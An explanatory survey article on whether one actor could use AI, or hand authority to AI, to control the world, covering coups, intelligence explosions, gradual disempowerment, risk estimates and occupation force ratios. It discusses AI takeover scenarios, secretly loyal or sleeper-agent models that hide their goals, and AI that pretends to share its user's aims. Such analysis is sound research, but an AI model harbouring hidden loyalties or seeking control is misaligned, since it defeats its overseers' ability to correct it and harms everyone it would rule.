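# Could an AI be given control of the world, and what would it take to keep it?

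## What would it mean for an AI to control the world?

AI control of the world is a scenario in which one actor uses very capable artificial intelligence to rule everyone else, or gives an AI system the authority to do so. The actor might be a government, a company, a coalition of states or one person. Researchers who study AI risk ask whether a large lead in AI could give one actor overwhelming power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers what very rapid AI progress might bring, including the extreme case in which one country, company or person ends up with almost all global power. Historians and political theorists have long asked how a few people manage to rule many, and why conquerors can win a war and then fail to govern.

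### Dominance, conquest and influence

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Dominance is the extreme form of this power, the lasting ability to get one's decisions carried out across the world and to stop anyone from taking that ability away. A ruler who is obeyed everywhere but could be toppled by a rival next year is not dominant, nor is a state that nobody dares to attack but whose orders are not followed beyond its own border.

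Influence is much less than control. If half the world's offices relied on one company's AI, that company would shape many decisions, but governments could still tax it, regulate it or break it up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain how influence would become harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

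Conquest means defeating or disarming those who could use force to oppose control. It comes before control but does not guarantee it, as the United States and its allies found in Iraq after 2003. The next stage is usually occupation, in which an outside power rules people who have not accepted it as their government.

Much of the AI literature deals with conquest under the name "decisive strategic advantage". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines this as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination, meaning a lead large enough to defeat all opposition. Whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the period, since one sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since an AI that wrecked civilisation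 and perished with it would not have dominated anyone.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case for expecting such a lead from the statements of people who believe in it. In this argument, AI systems take over the work of AI research, so the leading developer pulls further ahead. The leader turns its advantage into weapons, such as missile defences and cyberattacks that disable an opponent's ability to retaliate. It neutralises its opponents with little loss to itself, then maintains a world order that nobody can challenge. Nearly all of the argument is about the steps before this last one. Amadori and colleagues themselves doubt that the winning state would remain internally stable, because whoever controlled the AI could turn it against the state's own institutions.

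The usual name for this end state, a "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would count, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) whose plans no other entity could thwart.

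Bostrom also imagines a machine that enforces only a few background conditions, such as basic security, so discreetly that people hardly notice it from day to day. What control would take depends on its scope, because an actor that only wants to stop others from building rival weapons or rival AI has far less to administer than one that wants to run every province.

In one respect, a world ruler would be more secure in power than a national dictator. A badly run state loses ground to its competitors, foreign armies may invade it, its people may leave, and better societies abroad give would-be reformers a model. Bostrom observes that none of this would work against a bad singleton. He thought a singleton might even be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Later writers use the term "lock-in" for a state of affairs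 that persists for a very long time because nothing left in the world can change it. But Bostrom's claim depends on the singleton being able to prevent internal challenges, and that is most of the difficulty.

### Who would be ruling

An AI could stand at the centre of such an order in three ways, which differ in who has the last word.

An actor may rule through AI by making the decisions itself and having an AI workforce carry them out. This workforce consists of many copies of AI systems doing the work of officials, analysts, soldiers or engineers. The actor can still overrule or replace the systems. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's report on AI-enabled coups examines how a small group might reach that position.

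An actor may instead hand its authority to an AI, which then rules. Members of a coalition might prefer this because they trust the AI more than they trust one another, and a dictator might want his policies to outlive him. Whoever hands over authority can no longer count on being able to reverse the AI's decisions.

An AI may also take power without being given it, in pursuit of goals that its developers never meant it to have. That is a separate question with a large literature of its own. To keep power, such an AI would still need most of the same things, including working machines, energy and some way to deal with people who fight back. But it would have no human master to stay loyal to, and if it had no use for people, it could kill them all instead of governing and feeding them. An actor who wants subjects could not do this. Amadori and colleagues find that extinction is the most common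 outcome predicted by writers who expect humans to lose control of superintelligence.

People who rule through an AI can gradually lose power to it without anyone deciding that they should. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to Ming China, where the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 so that all executive power would lie with the throne. One person could not do all that work, so the court had to create a Grand Secretariat, whose officials drafted the decisions. The emperor kept the exclusive right to approve a draft or write a new one. But a ruler short of time mostly approves, so the drafters gained the actual governing power and the emperor's approval became a formality. The paper predicts that fluent AI drafts will speed up the same drift, because checking a draft properly means doing the work again. This is an analogy without measurements, but it identifies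 a weakness in any plan where one person or a dozen people decide for eight billion, since their decisions matter less as the AI does more of the work.

### Why rulers have needed the ruled

An old reason to doubt that so few could rule so many comes from David Hume's 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. Hume was puzzled that the many submit so easily to the few, although the many are stronger. Since "Force is always on the side of the governed", he reasoned, rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs that their government benefits people in general and is as good as any other they could easily get, and their beliefs about who has a right to power and to property.

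Hume applied this to the harshest regimes as well as the mildest. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his mamluks or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". The argument therefore has a strong version, that a government needs the acceptance of the population at large, and a weak version, that it needs only the people with the weapons to be willing. The weaker requirement is much harder to avoid.

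Hume argued that fear and reward can't be the original source of a tyrant's power, because both work only if he already has authority. Nobody looks for favours from a ruler whom no one obeys. A single man's bodily force "can reach but a small way", so a subject who fears the tyrant really fears the people who would carry out his orders, and the tyrant's power depends on what everyone presumes those people will do. This argument assumes that a ruler has only one human body's strength and must rely on other people for the rest. If a ruler could use force against everyone through something that held no opinions of its own, fear might be enough to establish authority.

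The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) identified this exception in *On Violence*. She distinguished power, which exists only while people act together, from violence, which relies on implements. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, she argued, but the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons change hands, as happened within hours in the Hungarian revolution. An occupier also needs people to obey, so it will immediately look for a native power base, a Quisling government, to support its rule. Even a totalitarian ruler depends on secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased.

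In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), Arendt quoted a forecast that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years". More than half a century later, most soldiers are still human. This is a good reason to distrust predictions of when robots will replace soldiers, but a weaker reason to doubt that they ever will.

### The hypothesis that AI ends this dependence

The current version comes from Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published in August as the first post on a blog at OpenAI. Ball heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and earlier advised the White House on AI. He wrote the post in his own name, not as the company's position. When Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, asked him about work and incomes under AI, Ball named the concentration of power as the primary issue.

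Ball gives Hume's remark about opinion an economic basis. Political power has rested on the labour of soldiers and police who enforced the ruler's will, a large bureaucracy that administered it, and people whose taxed wages and production paid for both. Each group could withhold something, so rulers had to bargain. Ball lists three changes that could end that bargain. Autonomous systems may let states project force at home and abroad without cooperative soldiers or police, states may draw their revenue from the output of data centres, and AI could run most of the bureaucracy. People might then lose their bargaining power even if they kept their votes and written rights.

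*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to hold, takes a similar view. It notes that illegitimate power grabs have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and that AI could make all of these people unnecessary. Stead and Hobbs add that heads of state have also had to keep an inner circle of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on their side, and that loyal AI systems could weaken or replace it.

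The testable hypothesis is that AI could let one actor keep control of the world without the willing cooperation of any large number of people. Ball's post gives no evidence that this is possible. He discusses only what "may" or "could" happen, and he writes mainly about states and their own citizens, not about a conqueror ruling the citizens of other states. If even one indispensable kind of work still depended on people who could refuse to do it, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

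Oil states offer a partial test of the point about revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) likens a government living on AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper also claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Oil revenue makes governments less dependent on taxpayers, but they still need people to work as soldiers, police and clerks.

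Machines may also shift the dependence to other people instead of ending it. Roger Berkowitz, writing on Arendt in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), pointed out that people must still build, program and maintain drones, so no tyrant is fully autonomous. He did not find this very reassuring, because a programmer or an electrician can justify going to work under a violent regime far more easily than a secret policeman can.

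Refusal has mattered in the past. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for that kind of disobedience. Anthropic proposes training the AI itself to refuse. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to decline to help even when Anthropic is the one asking. If such training held, a ruler who replaced people with this AI would still depend on something that could refuse on moral grounds, so an actor bent on dominance would try to get an AI that wouldn't.

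### What remains after a military victory

Suppose an actor has defeated every army that opposed it. Seven tasks remain, and none of them is ever finished.

- The actor has to staff the coercive force. Someone or something must patrol, guard, arrest and sometimes shoot, and where that stops, orders turn into requests.
- It has to win collaborators or replace them. A collaborator is a member of the ruled population who does the ruler's work, willingly or under pressure, such as a police officer, a tax clerk or an engineer at a power station. With neither collaborators nor machines that can do their jobs, the actor controls little beyond what its forces can see.
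- It has to administer. Courts, water, pay and permits need daily decisions, and people whom the government fails will start to obey whoever provides these things.
- It has to suppress resistance, ideally before scattered opponents find one another.
- It has to supply the machines with electricity, parts and chips, and the people with food and medicine.
- It has to keep rivals disarmed. One state or company that secretly rebuilds its weapons, or trains a competing AI, can reopen the war.
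- It has to keep the AI loyal. An AI that comes to serve someone else, or its own ends, takes the whole apparatus with it in working order.

Ball's three changes concern coercive force, administration and the means of paying for supplies. They do much less to settle the other items on the list.

Failure at any one task can end control because the others depend on it. If spare parts run out, for example, the ruler can run fewer patrols. Collaborators then lose their protection and stay at home, so the ruler hears less about who is organising against it. Having more tasks also creates more ways to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven tasks had a 99 per cent chance of success in any given year, independently of the others. The chance of all seven succeeding throughout would be about 93 per cent over one year and about 3 per cent over fifty years.

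Real regimes do better than that sum suggests, partly because they repair failures and make up for one weakness with another strength. A ruler short of machines, for instance, can recruit more collaborators. Arendt also noted that quite impotent regimes have survived for long periods because nobody tested them. The shakier part of the sum is its assumption that the tasks succeed or fail independently. In an AI-run order, that assumption could be wrong in either direction. A capable AI workforce might do well at most of the tasks at once. But if copies of one system run the police, the ministries and the factories, a single fault or act of disloyalty could stop all of them at the same time.

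## How could an actor put an AI in control?

Nobody controls the world today, so nobody can give control of it to an AI. A president can put an AI in charge of a ministry and a company can let one run its factories, but neither can transfer authority over people who don't obey them. An actor that wants an AI to rule everyone must therefore gain dominance first, or a coalition that already holds most of the world's power must agree to hand that power to the AI.

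Both are far from the current situation. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. On those figures, a coalition with more than half of the world's output would need at least three countries. Output is only a rough guide to power, however. Russia's economy is far smaller than that of the United States, but a coalition that left Russia out would still have to take its nuclear weapons into account.

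Researchers have described four ways an AI could come to control the world. The major powers could create an AI institution by agreement. A small group could use AI to seize a leading state, then extend its control to the rest of the world. One state or company could outgrow all the others. Or governments and firms could each hand over work to AI until it runs nearly everything, without anyone having decided that it should.

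### Agreement among the powers

The major powers could jointly decide to let an AI enforce a set of rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set up an institution to do this and give it the means to defend itself. Without those means, it could only advise, since any large member could ignore a ruling it disliked.

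Agreement becomes hard when the members have to arm the institution, because they can no longer back out once the AI has weapons. A government that expects its lead to grow does better by waiting, and the agreement would achieve little without that government.

Each member would also want proof that the AI had no secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect such loyalties to be very difficult to detect, especially if the developer is technically far ahead of whoever inspects its work. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI.) Rivals could train the AI together and monitor one another, but then they would have to share their best methods.

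Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, gives a more detailed proposal for a shared project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive work a person can. The note argues that the first project to build it might become a de facto world government, and that this possibility is a reason to prefer a project run by a coalition of democratic countries over one run by a company or a single government. The coalition would run the project under a temporary arrangement and renegotiate the terms after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did.

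The author doesn't propose a vote for everyone on Earth, partly because the United States would have to give up so much power that it might prefer to proceed alone. Another concern is what a global electorate would choose. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

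Votes within the coalition are also hard to allocate. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Giving every person one vote would let a country gain power by increasing its population, which might become easy once digital citizens exist. The author therefore wants to fix voting weights based on countries' current sizes, but admits that these weights could eventually become very disproportionate.

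Countries outside the coalition might steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. The author proposes offering them large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. It is hard to see what would make these assurances credible, because the coalition would be promising never to use an advantage that outsiders could not later take away.

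Even if all this worked, people would probably keep final authority. The author expects that the most obvious arrangement would give a governing board the final say wherever the AI's written principles were unclear or needed changing. The board would then be ruling through the AI. For the AI itself to rule, the members would have to give up the board's power to overrule it, and the author gives no argument for doing that.

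The cooperative plan with the most detailed scenario is more modest, and depends on the United States and China jointly regulating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the scenario, which comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for AI 2027, and runs year by year to 2040. The blog's author, who wrote some of the text, calls it a wish list and not a prediction. In it, the United States makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart the Americans. So even a scenario written to go well needs one of the two main powers to make no mistakes, and the result is only an agreement to restrain AI. An agreement to obey an AI would require much more of both governments.

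### Seizing a leading state

A small group would not need anyone's agreement if it could take over a state by force or stealth. Davidson and colleagues examine how AI might let a few people, or just one, do this even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try. Their argument assumes AI well beyond the systems of 2025 that can outperform top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

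Developers could build an AI workforce to be loyal to the head of its institution. Davidson and colleagues don't think this would happen by default, because they expect pressure for systems that follow the law, especially in the military and government, where scrutiny will be significant. But in one of their examples, tensions with a rival power lead a military to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots then sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

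Even a careful buyer would miss secret loyalties in an AI system. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into the one after it, and armies might eventually buy the later systems. Davidson and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them, as evidence that this is more than speculation. These experiments show that a model can have a hidden disposition, but it is much harder to show that the disposition would survive several generations of training and a military's own tests.

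The remaining danger is that a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves, perhaps on grounds of security. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI project could run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, if AI by then gets as much out of its computing power as the human brain does. That is a large assumption, but a conspirator with even a million tireless AI planners, and no human colleagues who might leak the plan, would have an advantage that no previous plotter has had. Exclusive access would also make the other dangers worse, since the same systems could work on hiding a secret loyalty from inspectors.

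One defence is to train models to refuse to help with coups. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against this into their contracts with governments and into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. AI systems that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties or to get round security. Independent groups should test whether models follow these rules, and each developer's security should hold against its own senior executives. Anthropic's constitution already has such a rule, which covers even requests from Anthropic.

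Refusal is good protection against a general or a minister who has to use somebody else's model, but poor protection against the people who control the training, because they can train the model not to refuse. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but argue that no single person can remove all of them, because government oversight and technically enforced terms of service involve more than one party. They also expect that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear chance, so a safeguard that delays or complicates the attempt may prevent it.

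An actor could also put an AI in control without meaning to. If a coup plotter relies on an AI that only pretends to share his aims, he might win the coup and then lose the country to the AI. Davidson and colleagues consider this quite possible, because a plotter would be unlikely to rely on an obviously disloyal AI but might not detect hidden disloyalty.

Even a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one country. Past coups have needed only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, because a state already has a chain of command and many of its officials go on obeying whoever holds the capital. There is no worldwide chain of command to take over, so a group that seized Washington would gain the American armed forces and tax system but no authority in Beijing or Delhi. It might also lose most of America's allies within a week.

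80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* raises the possibility that a hostile foreign government could make another country's military AI loyal to itself. This could work on many countries at once only if they bought their systems from the same few suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that each government buy military AI from several independent providers, which would also help against this threat. States that distrust one another would presumably also avoid buying military AI from one another.

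Davidson and colleagues argue that very rapid AI development might give one country extreme dominance over the rest, and that a coup there could then lead to control of the whole world. They name the United States as the current leader and China as a possible future one. This path depends on the country already being dominant, because a coup would only change who controls its lead.

### Outgrowing everyone else

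The argument that such a lead could arise depends on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI. *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI would choose the principles it is trained on, and so would control the AI and whatever that AI builds. If progress then accelerated sharply, the project would soon have superintelligence while everyone else did not. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence, though the author calls this list speculative. How much of it happened would depend on how fast progress became, how long it lasted, and whether the project could sustain it without relying on outsiders.

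Some arithmetic shows how fast an actor would have to grow if economic size were what mattered. Take a state that starts with a quarter of world output and needs nine-tenths of it before it can impose its will, a threshold chosen only for illustration. The ratio of its output to everyone else's has to rise from 1:3 to 9:1, which is a factor of 27. If the state grows at a rate *a* and the rest of the world at a rate *b*, the number of years this takes is

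ln 27 / ln((1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*)).

If the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent a year, a state growing at 5 per cent would need about 170 years, one growing at 30 per cent would need 14, and one whose economy doubled every year would need 5. A company that started with 1 per cent of world output would need about 10 years even if its output doubled every year.

An ordinary lead in economic growth would not give an actor control of the world, because rivals would have generations to copy whatever produced it. Britain industrialised first and acquired the largest empire in history, but it never ruled the other great powers, and several of them caught up. An intelligence explosion would have to produce growth unlike any on record to give an actor control. An actor might gain control sooner by turning its AI lead into weapons without waiting for its economy to grow. It would still have to deal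 with rivals' nuclear forces, which can deter a state with 90 per cent of world output just as effectively as one with 25 per cent.

Rivals would also act before the lead became decisive. *AGI and World Government* suggests that other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential components for making semiconductors, until the leader shared its model weights. The leverage from withholding components depends on the chip industry remaining divided among several countries. A coalition that included the entire supply chain would be much harder to pressure. So although the multilateral project the paper proposes makes a single dictator less likely, it also makes it easier for the project's members, acting together, to dominate everyone else.

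The author considers a private company the least likely of the candidates to become a world government, because the company's own government has far greater force, can monitor what it does, and can take it over or threaten to.

That assumes the government stays independent of the company. In a scenario that Rose Hadshar described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a small group of oligarchs never has to confront the American government. Elections continue, the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, the oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe. This is a plausible way to lose a democracy without a coup, but it is less convincing as a way to rule the world. It works by keeping voters in one country content, and that would not bring China's government under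 the oligarchs' influence.

Some people, including the technologist Ramez Naam, doubt that a single leader will emerge. In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam argues that competition between several companies with closed models makes a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it less likely still. He wants AI to be spread widely, but says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Competition among companies today is evidence against the idea that AI naturally ends in monopoly. It is weaker evidence about a period in which AI systems do the research, because a lead of a few months might then matter far more than it does now. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the leader's advantage would grow or shrink at that stage, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

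The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the broader objection that stories about all-powerful machines confuse intelligence with power, according to Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*. He thinks a highly capable AI that wanted to remake the planet would run into planning permission, lawsuits and public anger long before it got far. This is a fair point about an AI acting alone, or about a company that has to build data centres and factories under laws it doesn't make. It applies much less to a government, which can change planning law and ignore the lawsuits, though the same obstacles would remain in every other country.

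### Handing over one piece at a time

No single actor can give an AI control of the world, but many actors could each hand over the part they control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, states and cultures without any AI or person making a coordinated bid for power. Companies and ministries would adopt AI because it did the work better or more cheaply, and those that held back would lose out to those that didn't. It would also be hard to use one part of society to protect another. If a government tried to keep people in work, for instance, the firms that profited from replacing them could spend some of that money to change the policy.

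This process may produce thousands of AI systems that work for different owners under different laws. Together they would not be a singleton, even if people could no longer steer the result. A single AI would be in control only if most institutions had adopted the same one, or if their separate systems came to act together. An actor seeking control could hardly count on this, though a company whose AI ran most of the world's offices would have an advantage over anyone who tried one of the other methods. Delegation is also easier to undo than conquest, at least at first. A ministry can take back a task as long as it still employs people who know how to do it and can accept the loss in speed. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that societies would manage this, because any institution that took back its work would be at a disadvantage against the rest.

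In late 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue over whether some AI developers intended to hand control to AIs. Critics call the idea "handoverism". Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects many of the arguments on his blog, describes it in *Being Against Handoverism* as planning to let AIs take charge. He asks whether the laboratories' plans amount to "our AIs take over the world, except, you know, for the right reasons".

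Dean Ball, the OpenAI writer on the concentration of power, called handoverism a "silent consensus". The alignment researcher Jan Leike denied that there was such a consensus and disavowed the idea. Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that executives at other companies were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz suspects that "top AI executives" in that report mostly means OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, so the story is weak evidence about what people at Anthropic believe. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also opposed the idea in November, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

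Hardly anyone in this exchange defends a handover as a goal. The disagreement is about whether the companies are heading for one anyway. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations keep converging on giving more of themselves to AI, whatever they set out to do. The writer Ruxandra Teslo found a sense of helplessness among the people building the technology, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. This is close to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the people feeling it are those doing the work, though a few remarks can't show how common the feeling is.

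Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to keep control, proposes using AI to monitor other AI, and keeping trustworthy systems far enough ahead of untrustworthy ones that the latter never become dangerous. Mowshowitz objects that this needs a limit on how fast AI progresses, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz believes that the only plan that avoids a handover and is no worse in other respects is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, every developer building superintelligence is working towards a handover, even if its executives say otherwise. That conclusion would not follow if such a limit could be made to work.

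Either way, an AI company can hand over only what it controls. It can let AI systems run its research, and Apollo Research, a group that warns of the risks of such handoffs, has asked the government to require reports on how much of this research is already automated. But the company cannot hand over society by itself. Governments, armies and other firms would also have to hand over control, one at a time or under pressure, and participants in the present dispute have said little about why they would.

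### How likely the routes are

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post in Forethought's newsletter by the LessWrong user "nonplus", gives the most explicit probabilities. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. More than half of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader come to about 8 per cent, a lower figure mainly because governments can watch the companies on their territory and intervene.

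The alliance between a president and a company is rated so highly because each partner would remove the other's main obstacle. A company trying to take control has to worry mostly about what its government would do, while a president planning a coup mainly lacks the right AI. Together, they would still have to deal with the rest of the world.

The 23 per cent figure applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. An overall probability requires multiplying it by the chance that both conditions hold. If that chance were 50 per cent, the figure would contribute about 12 per cent. The second condition is especially hard to meet. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave a series of lectures in 2026 that 80,000 Hours published with an introduction as *One of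 AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He believes that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of the AI itself taking over would be something like a coin flip. If the AI did take over, a group of 25 trying to rule might find that it could not control its own AI systems.

The estimate also rests almost entirely on personal judgement, as nonplus acknowledges. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Such a model can reveal inconsistencies, such as a total that doesn't match its parts, but it can't add evidence. The ranking of the routes seems more useful than the percentages, because readers can check the argument behind it, which is about who can stop whom.

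Much of this work also comes from one organisation, Forethought, which published the coup report, the note on world government and the November estimates. Hadshar, who works there, also wrote 80,000 Hours' article on extreme power concentration. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post calling for more people to study the subject, finds that three organisations, including the writer's own, do most of the research. These sources may agree because they share assumptions.

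Sceptics complain that scenarios of AI catastrophe skip steps. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doom predictions ask for a close look at the pathways to disaster and at the assumptions behind seemingly precise numbers. They disclaim any expertise in AI, but say that in their experience technologies behave differently in the real world than in the "frictionless environments of spreadsheets". That complaint applies directly to the November estimates.

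*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), by researchers who take the dangers seriously, identifies the same lack of concrete causal pathways from hazard to harm and proposes pathways for six commonly discussed risks. These include sudden and gradual loss of control, but the paper does not list a seizure of power by people with obedient AI as a separate risk.

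Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute are running a larger review, *Solving the Right Problem*, to collect every published account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, because researchers and officials may be working from different accounts without realising it. RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language news item that quotes a co-author from MIT FutureTech, reports what appear to be the first results. The researchers screened 3,184 documents and found 58 that describe at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia. Those 58 contain 95 scenarios.

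That is under 2 per cent of the documents, though many of the others may not have been meant to describe a complete path. According to the news item, 1 of the 95 scenarios involves people ruling through AI, but its three groups add up to only 64 (60, 1 and 3), so at least one of the counts is wrong or incomplete. The researchers warn that the number of scenarios in a category does not indicate how likely they are.

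In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) assessed the quality of the arguments. They searched two databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and found 233 contributions. After they removed duplicates and articles that did not fit, at least two of them read each of the remaining 81 papers. They found many bold claims with little support, including models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of tipping points. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or how people would respond.

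Bareis and colleagues criticize stories about an AI that escapes human control, so their criticism only partly applies to the routes described here. They left out blogs and other publications without peer review, where most of the writing on human-led seizures of power has appeared, and they ran their search before Forethought published its coup report. Davidson and colleagues do discuss soldiers, officials and governments. But the strongest version of the argument depends on a jump from leading in AI to disarming every other power without bloodshed, and Bareis and colleagues found this kind of step unsupported in the papers they read.

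## How many soldiers or machines would it take to hold the world?

Holding a country often takes far more people than defeating its army. About 300 American special forces soldiers, with air power and Afghan allies, toppled the Taliban in 2001, according to Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003), but some 15,000 troops were in Afghanistan afterwards. The United States won in Kosovo without ground troops, but NATO then sent nearly 50,000 soldiers to the province, which is about one-fortieth the size of Iraq. So even if an AI could disarm every other power without a battle, whoever it worked for would still have to police their territory.

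Military planners estimate the size of the force needed to hold a territory with a force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. In a world ruled through AI, the count would include machines that do the work of soldiers and police.

### Where the ratio comes from

An older rule of thumb was based on the number of guerrillas instead of inhabitants, and held that each guerrilla tied down 10 to 12 government soldiers. Richard Clutterbuck, a British officer who wrote about the war in Malaya, called this nonsense in 1966. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) explains why the number of inhabitants matters more. Most of the force stays in one place to protect the inhabitants from insurgents and cut off any support the inhabitants might give them, so a larger population requires more soldiers even when there are few guerrillas.

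Quinlivan, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, counted the soldiers and police in six past operations.

| Operation | Security force | Population | Force per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | 1 constable per 450 civilians | not given | 2.2 |
| United Nations in Cambodia | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
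| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

For comparison, the United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in ordinary times.

Forces with the same ratio can have very different degrees of control, as in Germany and Cambodia. The American constabulary in Germany was entirely adequate for keeping public order and controlling the black market in a country that had surrendered. The UN force in Cambodia had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible means of coercing or protecting anyone, even though it also supervised about 60,000 Cambodian police. Brutality did not make a small force sufficient in Punjab. Although human rights groups accused Indian forces there of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, India still needed 115,000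 men.

Quinlivan's 1995 article describes the forces that governments used, whether or not they won, and calls the cases "suggestive rather than definitive". It does not contain the rule, often credited to him, that success takes 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents. Small Wars Journal, for example, wrongly reports that he reached this conclusion from 13 cases.

Quinlivan came closer to a rule in 2003, during the occupation of Iraq. He warned in *RAND Review* that the United States had yet to provide the troop levels historically needed to stabilise a country after a war (Dobbins, Quinlivan and colleagues, 2003). *Three Not-So-Easy Pieces, Cont'd* (Belton, 2003) quotes his calculation that, at 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, Iraq would need 500,000 foreign troops, and that keeping them there would take a pool of 2.5 million.

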